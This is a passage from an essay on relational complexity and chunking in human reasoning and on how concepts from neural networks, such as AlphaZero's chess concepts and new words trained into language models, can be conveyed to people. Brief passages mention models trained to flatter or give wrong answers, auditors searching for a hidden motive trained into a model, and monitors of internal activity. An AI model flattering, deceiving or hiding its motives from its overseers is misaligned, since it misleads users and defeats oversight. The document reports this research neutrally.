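| Boshuizen and colleagues | Clinical concepts | Long-used | In memory, from medical training |

All of these chunks differ from the runner's heat index, because the runner can't work out the humidity from the number 41 alone. The numerals come closest to the index, because people learn V and X as whole symbols and have no reason to think of them as pairs of strokes. But the strokes were on the screen, so a person who thought to look for them could find them.

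A person who receives a ready-made chunk never had access to the relations inside it, so "temporarily inaccessible" is the wrong description. Spending more time or effort on the chunk itself will not reveal them. The person has to learn them for the first time, which requires outside information, including at least the names of the variables and some cases in which they vary. This matters for concepts taken from neural networks, which would often reach people as ready-made chunks.

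An experiment could test this. Suppose researchers invent an index of growing conditions that depends on water, light and soil. One group learns to work out the index from them, while another sees only its value. Both groups practise predicting harvests from the index until they do equally well. The researchers then ask what would happen to the index if the light were halved and the soil improved. The group that learned to work out the index should answer slowly but mostly correctly, and the other group should do no better than guessing. Repeating the questions a year later would show whether a chunk that people built themselves becomes harder to open after they have used it only as a whole.

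The most informative group would be a third one that practised with the bare index and received the formula only afterwards. If they soon caught up with the people who had built the index, a ready-made chunk would be a minor handicap that a good explanation could remove. If they went on treating the index as a single number, it would matter a great deal whether people learn the parts of a concept before or after they start using it.

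## Segmentation and the cost of planning the steps

The formula in that experiment would let people work out the index in steps, which is segmentation. Long addition is also segmented, and each step relates at most two digits, a carried digit and their total, so the load of the hardest step stays the same however long the numbers are.

Halford and colleagues assume that people minimize this load by relating no more variables at once than a task requires. They give counting as another example of segmentation, since nobody can take in the exact size of a large set at a glance. The steps of a segmentation can be hard to find even when they are easy to carry out. Children partly work out for themselves how to count and put things in order, but they generally learn long addition from a teacher.

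### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move a stack of discs from peg A to peg C, one at a time, without placing any disc on a smaller one. The discs are numbered from smallest to largest. With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves.

| Move | Disc | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | C |
| 2 | 2 | A | B |
| 3 | 1 | C | B |
| 4 | 3 | A | C |
| 5 | 1 | B | A |
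| 6 | 2 | B | C |
| 7 | 1 | A | C |

Every move is trivial to make, but the first is hard to choose. Disc 3 has to go to C, so disc 2 must first go to B, so disc 1 must go to C before that. Halford and colleagues write this as

prior(shift(3, C), prior(shift(2, B), shift(1, C))),

where "prior" means that the second item has to happen before the first. Three discs and three destinations fill six roles, which is more than people can relate in one decision.

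A player can get around this by chunking discs 1 and 2 into a small tower. To move disc 3 to C, the player must first move the small tower to B. That decision has four roles: disc 3, its destination, the small tower and its destination. The player then considers discs 1 and 2 separately and sees that moving disc 2 to B requires first moving disc 1 to C. This decision also has four roles. The same method splits the eight roles of the first four-disc move into three decisions of four roles each. In general, n discs give 2n roles and n − 1 such decisions.

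Only the first move and every fourth move after it need planning, which for three discs means moves 1 and 5. Halford and colleagues report that this analysis fits records of people solving the puzzle, who seem to consider no more than one goal and one subgoal at a time.

The puzzle is weaker evidence for a limit of exactly four. Disc 3 always goes to C, and under the theory's rule, anything constant adds nothing to the load. A player who takes that goal for granted may be relating only the small tower and its destination to the goal. The puzzle does show that segmentation can depend on chunking, and that the right chunk may not be obvious, since the player has to think of two discs as one thing even though the rules forbid moving them together.

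### Easy steps that are hard to find

Halford and colleagues take another example from Sweller. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The solution takes three steps:

1. Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday.
2. Two days after Sunday is Tuesday, so today is Tuesday.
3. The day after Tuesday is Wednesday, so tomorrow is Wednesday.

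Each step relates a starting day, a number of days and a finishing day, which is well within the limit, but people still find the problem frustrating. The only known day comes at the end of the description, so they have to start there and reverse both "after" and "before". Until they work out how Friday, the day before yesterday, today and tomorrow fit together, they cannot tell which step to take first.

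The same problem is easy when written as arithmetic. If Sunday is 1 and Friday is 6, and x stands for tomorrow, then the day before yesterday is x − 3 and the problem becomes x − 3 + 5 = 6. This simplifies to x + 2 = 6, so x is 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday.

Sweller held that two problems with the same structure must have the same relational complexity, in which case relational complexity could not explain why one is so much harder. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* replies that the load depends on what people do, which differs between the two versions. Anyone who has learned to solve equations already has a procedure for the arithmetic, so planning takes almost no effort. Someone facing the word problem has to devise a procedure. Translating the words into an equation doesn't remove the difficulty, because it requires seeing how the two correspond.

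This explanation is plausible, but the reply contains no measurements to support it. The awkward phrases may also be hard to remember. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the wording the same and telling people only which step to take first. If the difficulty comes mainly from planning, that hint should remove most of it.

### Whether planning requires the whole structure

Cases like this support Halford and colleagues' claim that planning a segmentation depends on representing how the parts of the task relate. If those relations are too complex for a person to represent, they cannot find the steps without a teacher, and teachers can help with only a small share of the tasks people face. People therefore seem least able to segment the tasks that most require it, because a relation too large to consider in one decision is also too large to plan for.

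That is too pessimistic if it means that a planner must have the whole relation in mind at once. Planning can itself proceed in steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. A person can also discover a rule on a small case and then repeat it, as with the long products and parity strings discussed earlier. Even Halford and colleagues' examples of self-taught strategies depend on compact ideas. Children's understanding of what counting is guides how they count, and the idea of an ordered set guides how people put things in order.

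The argument is stronger for relations whose steps differ from one another, because solving a small case then helps little with a larger one. It is also stronger when it isn't apparent which variables interact. A planner who wrongly puts two interacting variables into separate steps may get a wrong answer and never find out.

Hummel and Holyoak's computer model of analogy, LISA, has run into this difficulty. *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally-plausible Cognitive Architecture* (2003) describes how this time-slot model finds the people and things in one story that correspond to those in another. It can hold only two or three propositions at once, so it has to work through a long story in pieces. By default it processes one proposition at a time, on the assumption that people avoid unnecessary effort. Some analogies can be solved only by considering several propositions together, and for these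 the researchers have to specify which ones to combine. When they wrote the paper, they had not found a way to automate this choice.

LISA can therefore carry out a segmentation that it could not have planned. The problem seems general. To know that two facts need to be considered together, a person has to know that they interact, and the surest way to find out whether they do is to consider them together.

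Simple cues can help order the propositions. LISA tends to start with those that matter most to its goal, then gives priority to those that are causally linked to the previous one or involve the same people. These cues don't require a representation of the whole story, and they produce roughly the order of a well-written narrative. They will fail when the propositions that interact have no such link.

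### Building a tower and predicting its order

In Andrews and Halford's experiments, children found it easier to build a tower of blocks than to predict its order. Given the clues "red above green" and "green above blue", a child can put red on green and then add blue underneath. The half-built tower records the result of the first step, so the child doesn't have to remember it. Once the tower is finished, the child can see that red is above blue without having combined the two clues mentally.

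This works because the clues come in a convenient order. Suppose the child instead hears "red above blue" and then "red above green". The order from top to bottom could be red, green, blue or red, blue, green, and the child needs a third clue, "green above blue", to settle it. To place green, the child has to relate all three blocks. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* uses a case like this to show that putting things in order can require ternary decisions. An adult who presents the clues in a helpful order has already done part of the planning.

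Order also matters when people reason without blocks. Hummel and Holyoak note that people find it easier to combine "x is larger than y" and "y is larger than z" in that order than in the reverse. Both orders contain the same information, but in the easier one each new item goes on the end of a series the person has already begun.

A child who can only build the tower has therefore shown less than a child who can predict the order. According to the reply, someone who can manage only the less demanding versions of transitive inference should not be credited with mastering it. That seems right for mental reasoning, though a child who knows to use blocks for problems of this kind has learned something useful.

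### Leaving out a variable

People who can neither chunk a relation nor find suitable steps may simplify it by leaving out a variable. This can look like segmentation because they still work through small parts one after another, but they never bring the missing variable back in a later step.

The earlier plant example, in which the effect of water depended on both light and soil, shows the drawback of this. Suppose a gardener considers water with light, ignoring soil, and then water with soil, ignoring light. Water adds 3.25 centimetres on average. It adds 1.25 more in the sun and 1.25 less in the shade, and 0.75 more in rich soil and 0.75 less in poor soil. The gardener estimates the effect of water in each combination of light and soil by adding the two relevant adjustments to the average.

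| Soil and light | Actual effect of water (cm) | Gardener's estimate (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Rich soil, sun | 6 | 5.25 |
| Rich soil, shade | 2 | 2.75 |
| Poor soil, sun | 3 | 3.75 |
| Poor soil, shade | 2 | 1.25 |

Every estimate is wrong by 0.75 centimetres, a quarter of the three-way interaction. That may be good enough for deciding how much to water. But the gardener wrongly believes that soil changes the effect of water in the shade, where the estimates for the two soils differ by 1.5 centimetres and the true effects are the same.

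People who simplify in this way can still be mostly right, as Halford and colleagues expect, but only for some relations. In the plant example, the simpler effects account for most of what happens. Parity has no simpler effects, so the gardener's method would do no better than guessing on parity problems.

Proportion is another case. Halford and colleagues point out that 8:4 and 27:2 form a valid analogy, since the first number is larger in both pairs, but not a proportion. A person who checks only which number is larger relates two variables at a time and will accept every true proportion, along with many false ones. If the only false proportions on a test had the larger number first in one pair and second in the other, this person would get full marks.

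### Grouping and order in analogies

Experiments on analogy suggest what happens when people take in a structure piece by piece. Hummel and Holyoak illustrate the problem with two short stories. In one, Tom loves Sally and buys a Honda. In the other, Mike loves Emily and buys a Mazda, and Bill buys a Toyota. The question is which car corresponds to the Honda.

A reader who starts with the purchases cannot tell whether Tom corresponds to Mike or Bill, and one who guesses Bill will carry that mistake into later matches. A reader who starts with the romances can match Tom with Mike, and the Honda then has to correspond to the Mazda. Because the second step uses the match from the first, the reader never needs to consider both facts about Tom together.

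Because LISA works from one story to the other, its accuracy should also depend on where it starts. Kubose, Holyoak and Hummel (1997), in *Asymmetries in Analogical Mapping*, tested this with pairs of stories that had the same structure. In some stories, causes and effects tied the facts together, which helps a reader see which facts to group. In others they did not. The model and the human participants showed the same pattern:

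| Starting story | Other story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Highest |
| Causal | Not causal | Lower |
| Not causal | Causal | Lower still |
| Not causal | Not causal | No different from the row above |

Causal links in the second story helped only when the starting story had them too. The two middle rows involve the same kinds of story and differ only in which kind people start from. A person who considered each structure as a whole should do equally well either way, so the difference in performance suggests that people match analogies in pieces and that the starting story determines the pieces.

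Later experiments tested grouping more directly. College students who processed several propositions together made more accurate matches than those who processed them individually, but only when the grouped propositions jointly constrained the answer strongly. Relational complexity theory would predict this, since considering facts together is worth the effort only if they interact. The result also confirms that serial presentation can reduce accuracy even when people eventually see every fact.

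Free capacity seems to matter too. In *The role of working memory in analogical mapping*, Waltz, Lad and colleagues (2000) asked people to match objects in one scene with objects in another, either singly or three at once. Some participants did this while remembering verbal material or doing a second task that demanded control of attention. Both kinds of load changed which objects people matched. Remembering the results of earlier steps may therefore leave less capacity for relating the items in the current step, even if storing and relating are partly separate.

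### Teaching the parts first

Educational researchers study the planning problem from the teacher's side, since a teacher can choose the steps for a learner. Sweller attributes the difficulty of material to element interactivity, the number of elements a learner has to consider together to understand it. Element interactivity is low for vocabulary, because a student can learn each word separately, and high for grammar, because the right place for a word depends on the other words in the sentence.

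This is close to relational complexity, and it also depends on the learner. A fluent speaker can treat a whole phrase as one element. Researchers can count the elements in a lesson fairly easily, but they need a teacher's judgment or a test of prior knowledge to know which ones a learner has already combined.

Lessons meant to promote understanding usually present all the interacting elements at once, which may overwhelm a beginner. Sweller, Pollock and Chandler (2002), in *Assimilating complex information*, developed a two-phase alternative. Learners first study the elements one at a time, without the connections that make them hard, and then study the full material. The first phase may leave them with a poorer understanding for a while, but the elements should then be familiar enough to take up less capacity when the connections are introduced.

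Five experiments compared this method with giving learners the full material in both phases. In two of the first four, beginners learned more from the isolated elements. The other two found no difference, probably because their participants already knew more about the subject. The fifth experiment supports this explanation, because people who had shown no benefit earlier did benefit when they studied a subject they knew less well.

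The comparison was demanding for the new method because the control group saw the full material twice and the other group saw it only once. For beginners, then, serial presentation can be good preparation for a complex relation. But everyone eventually saw the connections, so the experiments don't show that people can put the relation together from its isolated parts. They suggest that segmentation is a good way to form chunks, which then make the full relation small enough to consider.

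### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers constantly have to segment. Six aircraft form 15 pairs, any of which might be on course to come too close, and an instruction that resolves one conflict can create another.

In one experiment, 22 air traffic controllers found and resolved conflicts in still displays of traffic. They also sorted the displays by complexity and rated their difficulty. A measure of the complexity of relations between pairs of aircraft explained a substantial part of the differences in perceived difficulty and response time. The typical separation between aircraft and the time they spent in conflict also mattered.

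Later research suggests that a measure based on pairs, which fits the idea that controllers work through the traffic one pair at a time, is incomplete. This research treated the traffic as a network and measured how far the connections centred on a few aircraft. Including this measure improved predictions of workload and completion time, with both still and moving displays, even after accounting for individual aircraft and pairs. Centralised traffic was associated with less work, perhaps because a controller can deal with several conflicts by redirecting the one aircraft they share.

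If so, controllers benefit from a pattern that they would miss by checking pairs in isolation. It is less clear whether they relate many aircraft in one decision. They look at a display, and can see a cluster on it without the reasoning that the limit applies to. Years of practice may also have taught them to recognise common traffic patterns as chunks. These results are better evidence of how hard the job feels than of how much of the traffic pattern a controller grasps at once.

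### Correct answers and the whole relation

A person can follow steps to a correct answer without understanding why they work. One method for the Tower of Hanoi requires no goals. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed cycle, and on every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. The cycle is A, C, B and back to A with an odd number of discs, and A, B, C with an even number. With three discs, this produces the seven moves listed earlier. A player who knows only the method will solve the puzzle perfectly with ten discs, but may not know how to continue if someone else has moved a few of them.

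The weekday problem also shows the difference. Suppose three days before the day after tomorrow is Monday, and the question is what day it was yesterday. A person who has learned to work backwards will find that the day after tomorrow is Thursday, today is Tuesday and yesterday was Monday. Someone who grasps how the days are related can see that "three days before the day after tomorrow" is yesterday, and can answer Monday without working out the other days.

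In a 2012 restatement of the theory, Halford and colleagues say that segmentation, like chunking, makes people lose access to relations between variables. In 1998 they had said this only of chunking. The later claim makes sense, because a person may never relate a variable used in one step to a variable used in another. But the loss depends on which steps the person chooses. There are at least three ways to check the proportion 4/8 = 12/24, including dividing within each ratio, as described earlier, and each relates different pairs of numbers before comparing the results.

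| Method | First step | Second step | Pairs related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide within each ratio | 4/8 = 0.5 | 12/24 = 0.5 | 4 and 8, 12 and 24 |
| Divide across the ratios | 12/4 = 3 | 24/8 = 3 | 4 and 12, 8 and 24 |
| Multiply diagonally | 4 × 24 = 96 | 8 × 12 = 96 | 4 and 24, 8 and 12 |

Someone who uses only the first method has no reason to notice that each number on the right is three times its counterpart on the left. Knowing all three methods means having related all six pairs of numbers, although never all four numbers in one step.

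That is still not quite the same as understanding proportion. Suppose the 4 becomes 6 and the person has to restore the equality by changing one other number. They could change the 8 to 12, the 12 to 18 or the 24 to 16. With a calculator, they can check any of these by division, but to find them without trial and error, they need to know how a change in one term affects what the others must be, and that knowledge involves all four terms.

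## Neural network concepts given to people as single units

People who solve a problem in steps still handle its variables, a few at a time. Concepts from neural networks often reach people already chunked, as a set of examples, a word or a short description, much like the heat index in a weather app. A person may learn to recognise such a concept, or even use it to get right answers, without passing the test of access in every direction.

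### Teaching grandmasters by example

The most direct attempt to pass a concept from a network to people used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity, represented by a vector v. If z is the network's activity for a position, the position's score on the concept is v · z, found by multiplying each number in z by its counterpart in v and adding the results.

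To find a concept without naming it first, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had searched. They looked for a vector with as few non-zero entries as possible that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the activity at step t of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of a weaker one. The concept is then something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

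This produces many vectors, most of them useless for teaching. The researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different best moves, because the stronger version must have learned something late in its training that explained the difference. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than a fifth of the best moves. The early version trained on positions that exemplified the concept and was then tested on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. A novelty test kept only vectors that could be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters, which eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest. Fewer than 2 percent of the candidates survived both stages.

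Neither stage selected for concepts with few variables. The student network isn't subject to the human limit, so a concept it could learn might relate three variables or thirty. The length of the vectors, up to 16,384 numbers, doesn't show how many variables a concept relates.

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two grandmasters had the same set. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

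| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters improved from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The evidence that the grandmasters improved is decent, but weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each concept counts as one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The researchers call the study only a proof of concept.

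It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. But in their own test, student networks trained on a concept's positions improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even when the test positions were also random. The concept positions therefore taught something general as well as something specific. The grandmasters had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so nobody can separate the two effects in their scores.

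### Using a concept and stating it

One puzzle shows what it would mean to have the whole concept. The grandmaster wanted to place a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour seems pointless until several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White comes out better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. Without that advance, White would be lost.

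The value of the sacrifice therefore depends on the pawn, which is an interaction. Someone with access to this relation in every direction could say what happens to the plan if the pawn has not moved, or where the pawn must be for the plan to work. Participants in the study only had to give the best continuation in each position, which requires access in one direction, from the position to the move.

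The grandmasters also summarised their thinking in their own words. One explained AlphaZero's plan in another puzzle by saying that a queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a square and placed the queen better for a later pawn advance. This explains the one position well, but it doesn't state what that position has in common with the others that exemplify the concept. The player who saw these two puzzles improved from zero to two correct out of four on the concept.

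The researchers could not fully state the concept either. They describe it as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to gain a longer-term advantage, often by improving where the pieces stand, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what unites the examples. They also graphed how the concept relates to ones that already have names, and found links with controlling space and recapturing pieces. The graph links only pairs of concepts, so, like the smaller tables in the database examples, it can miss a relation that exists only among three or more.

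The grandmasters probably learned to use some of what AlphaZero's concepts contain. It is unknown whether they also understood the relations within those concepts, because they never saw a label for a concept or had to give one, and the puzzles didn't test that understanding.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used examples partly to avoid having to put the concepts into words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts, so people should coin new words for the machine concepts they need to learn and the human concepts they want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they trained one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more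 varied.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word as a vector. The researchers added a vector for a new word and trained only that vector, using 2,100 examples that each paired a request for the kind of answer the word stood for with a suitable reply. They did this for seven concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers, in Gemma, a small model from Google.

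They then asked Gemma what each new word meant. To check its answers, they replaced each word with Gemma's description and tested whether the model behaved the same way. The table shows how far each wording moved the model from its normal behaviour (0 percent) to that of the training examples (100 percent).

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym offered | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
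| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Existing words conveyed little of what the new words did, except for one-sentence answers. Longer descriptions did much better, though Gemma's description of the word for using "like" missed most of the effect. This supports using new words rather than existing ones. It also suggests that a model needs a description, not just a label, to express what a concept contains, when it can express the concept at all.

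A synonym can also work for a model while misleading a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, it gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". Passing the substitution test therefore shows only that a model can use a description.

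The new words behave like conceptual chunks in several ways. Each fills one place in a sentence, however complex its definition, and can be combined with others, as in a request for an answer that is both flattering and one sentence long. The model also did fairly well on requests that negated a new word. But almost all the concepts already had human names. The most interesting exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability. This concept has no everyday name and could depend on many properties of the text. The researchers trained the word together with words for shorter answers and for answers containing numbers, and could then ask for combinations of the three. Giving the model a few examples instead generally failed to control the probability concept. The experiments tested only models, so they do not show what a person would learn from the new words.

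### What an unfamiliar name costs the reader

Some older experiments did test people. Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the explanations that people used to answer questions about a machine learning system. Some explanations defined new units, which the researchers called cognitive chunks. An explanation about recipes might define "rich" as "contains butter or cream" and then use "rich" in its other rules. Other explanations defined no new units and repeated the full condition wherever it was needed.

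Among people who answered correctly, introducing new units added about 20 seconds to response times, while making the explanation longer added about 10 seconds. The number of new units had a significant effect in both subject areas tested, but the number of lines had one in only one area. People also took significantly longer when the explanation defined a unit separately than when it left the same content embedded in a line.

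*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found the same pattern. Defining units separately also made people less satisfied with the explanation. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a named unit to be easier to follow even if it took longer to read. Accuracy changed much less than response time.

These results are consistent with the claim that conceptual chunking makes reasoning easier, because people who had just read a definition had not yet had the repeated experience that forms a chunk. They had a name and had to look up its variables, which took time. Accuracy may have held up because they had the definition in front of them. Reasoning should get easier once readers no longer need the definition, but by then they may find it harder to recover the separate variables.

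More recent work on networks has mostly tested models rather than readers. The substitution test for new words, for instance, measures a model's behaviour, not how long a person needs to understand the description. Schut and colleagues tested people, but measured their agreement with AlphaZero's moves and didn't compare named concepts with unnamed ones. The difficulty of reading a new name is therefore better documented than the benefit of having learned it.

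### Labels written by other models

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express another network's activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. One autoencoder can have millions of features, so people don't label most of them by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system that uses a language model to write the labels and includes five new ways of scoring them.

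Such scoring usually treats a label as a prediction. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label, such as "medical text". A second model receives only the label and some new passages, and predicts which will activate the feature. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the label's score.

A label can score well and still omit an interaction. Suppose a feature is active for medical text unless the text is written for children. Of 1,000 test passages, 500 are medical and 25 of those are for children. The label "medical text" gives the right prediction for 975 passages, or 97.5 percent. But a person who relies on it will expect the feature to stay active when a doctor rewrites a leaflet for a child. They also cannot infer from a medical passage and an inactive feature that the passage is for children. The limit on relational complexity does not cause this failure,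 since only three variables are involved. The label leaves one of them out, and the score is still high because the exception is rare.

A better label would mention children. Scoring the current label on pairs of passages that differ only in their audience would reveal the omission. This test works when someone suspects which variable is missing, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of candidate variables.

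Researchers disagree about how often labels will have this problem. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65 percent in deeper layers. Familiar names therefore seem to fit worst in the layers closest to the network's decisions. The drop doesn't show that the deeper concepts have high arity, because a simple concept can also be unfamiliar.

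*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, is far more optimistic. It argues that most individual units in networks can be understood as they are, and that earlier researchers were misled by flaws in an old image model and by weak tools. Almost none of the units in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design. If that holds widely, naming features will be easier than many researchers feared. But a name may still not convey everything a unit responds to, because a person can see at once what most of the unit's examples have in common and miss an exception like the one for children.

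### Translating activity into text

A label has to cover everything a feature does. A newer approach instead describes the network's activity at one moment, using as many words as necessary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first copy turns a vector of activity into text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the vector accurately, so the text has to contain the information needed to do this.

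The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (error of the rebuilt vectors ÷ error from always guessing the average vector).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The pair scored about 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training and 0.6 to 0.8 afterwards.

That is impressive for ordinary text, but an interaction can still be lost at a score of 0.8. The same formula would give the gardener in the earlier plant example 0.79 for estimating the effect of water, and the missing fifth of the variance was exactly the three-way interaction. We can't tell from the score alone whether the missing part of a network's activity is noise or what made a concept worth translating.

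There is evidence that the text captures something the model uses. When a Claude model had to complete a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the text indicated that it was planning to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text to refer to a mouse, turned the original and edited versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, sometimes with odd results. Access in every direction requires tests like this, which change one thing and check what follows, but this one was small and covered only one direction. And the person only edited a word, while the second model worked out the consequences of the change.

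The text also contains mistakes. In the couplet example, it quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the input. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the explanations for their themes and checking them by other methods. That advice is awkward for a concept that relates many variables, because a theme omits the details of how the variables depend on one another.

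Even so, the explanations are useful. In one test, automated auditors tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the explanations and less than 3 percent without them.

*LatentQA* describes another method, which trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activity. In principle, a person could ask how a concept would change if one variable were different, then ask the same about another. This would give them access to the answers in every direction, much as a calculator gives access to the product of any two numbers. But they would still have to relate the answers themselves to understand the concept.

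People can also read a network's activity to monitor it for problems, a more practical aim than understanding its concepts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. By December 2026 the team had shifted its emphasis to research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is a concern that more of a model's thinking now happens internally, without appearing in its written reasoning. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect the internal activity directly. A monitor only has to detect that something is wrong, which it can do without giving anyone the whole concept behind the behaviour.

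### Whether a name is enough to think with

Names are more useful than the failures of labels suggest. A name lets people refer to a concept, notice when it recurs and gather experience of it. If the name always goes with the same pattern in a network, it also meets the condition for forming a chunk, and people can then relate the concept to other things, as they do with velocity. By the test for lossless chunks, a name that indicates only whether a concept is present loses nothing when the answer depends only on that presence. For example, someone who wants short answers from a model can use a word for them without knowing how the model produces them.

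The argument against this is that the familiar part of a concept is the easiest to name. In the chess puzzle, any grandmaster knows the ideas of provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen, but the conditions under which combining them works were new. A label such as "provoke a weakness, then sacrifice" would name the two familiar ideas but leave out the conditions. Schut and colleagues similarly warn that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts. A newly coined word avoids that resemblance, but it doesn't convey the conditions either, so someone has to teach them with examples or an explanation.

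On present evidence, a name is enough to refer to a concept and often to control a model with it, but not to work out what would happen if one of the variables inside the concept changed. Examples do better because they at least contain the variables, though the grandmasters' results don't show how much of the relation the grandmasters learned.

None of these studies measured the arity of the concept it transferred, so they are weak evidence for or against the pessimistic argument about neural networks. The chess concepts might relate only three or four things that no one had thought to put together, in which case teaching them doesn't test the limit. Or they might relate ten, and the grandmasters might have learned a simplified version that is right about half the time.

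Chess would be a good way to test this, because AlphaZero can evaluate positions that never occurred in a game. Researchers could pick six features of a puzzle, such as whether the pawn has advanced, and switch each on or off, giving up to 64 versions of the position. AlphaZero's evaluations would show how many of the features interact. The grandmasters could then say in which versions the plan still works. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar method for teaching, in which players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. A player who judged the effect of any single change correctly, but went wrong when the effect depended on several other features, would have learned to use the concept without learning all the interactions in it.

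## Neural network concepts explained in steps

A concept's name leaves out how its variables depend on one another. An explanation in steps could supply this, but only if someone can split what the network learned into pieces that each relate a few variables. Networks learn from data about the world through many small adjustments, and both the data and the adjustments may favour functions that people can split this way, even though almost no randomly chosen function of many variables can be.

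### Counting the interactions in a network

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studies this by hiding parts of a model's input. For example, when a language model is predicting the next word of a sentence, the researchers pick ten words or phrases in the sentence and replace different combinations of them with a neutral filler. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the sentence, and the model's confidence in its prediction varies among them. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) describes all 1,024 results as a sum of simple rules. An AND rule adds a fixed amount when every phrase in a set is visible, and an OR rule adds a fixed amount when at least one is. A rule's order is the number of phrases in its set.

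Ten phrases allow about 2,000 such rules, but few have a noticeable effect. The average number that did ranged from about 10 to 79 across the language, image and 3D-shape models that the group tested. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives a usual range of 50 to 150 per input for language models. The 100 strongest rules explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the outputs, and larger language models did not need noticeably more rules than smaller ones.

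This suggests segmentation could work. A person could go through 100 rules one at a time and keep a running total, so no step would relate more than three variables. Even a rule of order six is easy to check, because the person can tick off the phrases one by one.

That example also shows why order is not the same as arity. An AND rule of order six is a relation among seven variables, counting its effect, but a person can apply it by relating no more than three at a time. Order doesn't account for intermediate variables. Six-bit parity is easy to compute with a running result, but it takes 63 rules if only AND rules are allowed, one for each non-empty set of bits. The count also depends on which kinds of rule the researchers allow, since replacing a single OR rule over six phrases would take 63 AND rules.

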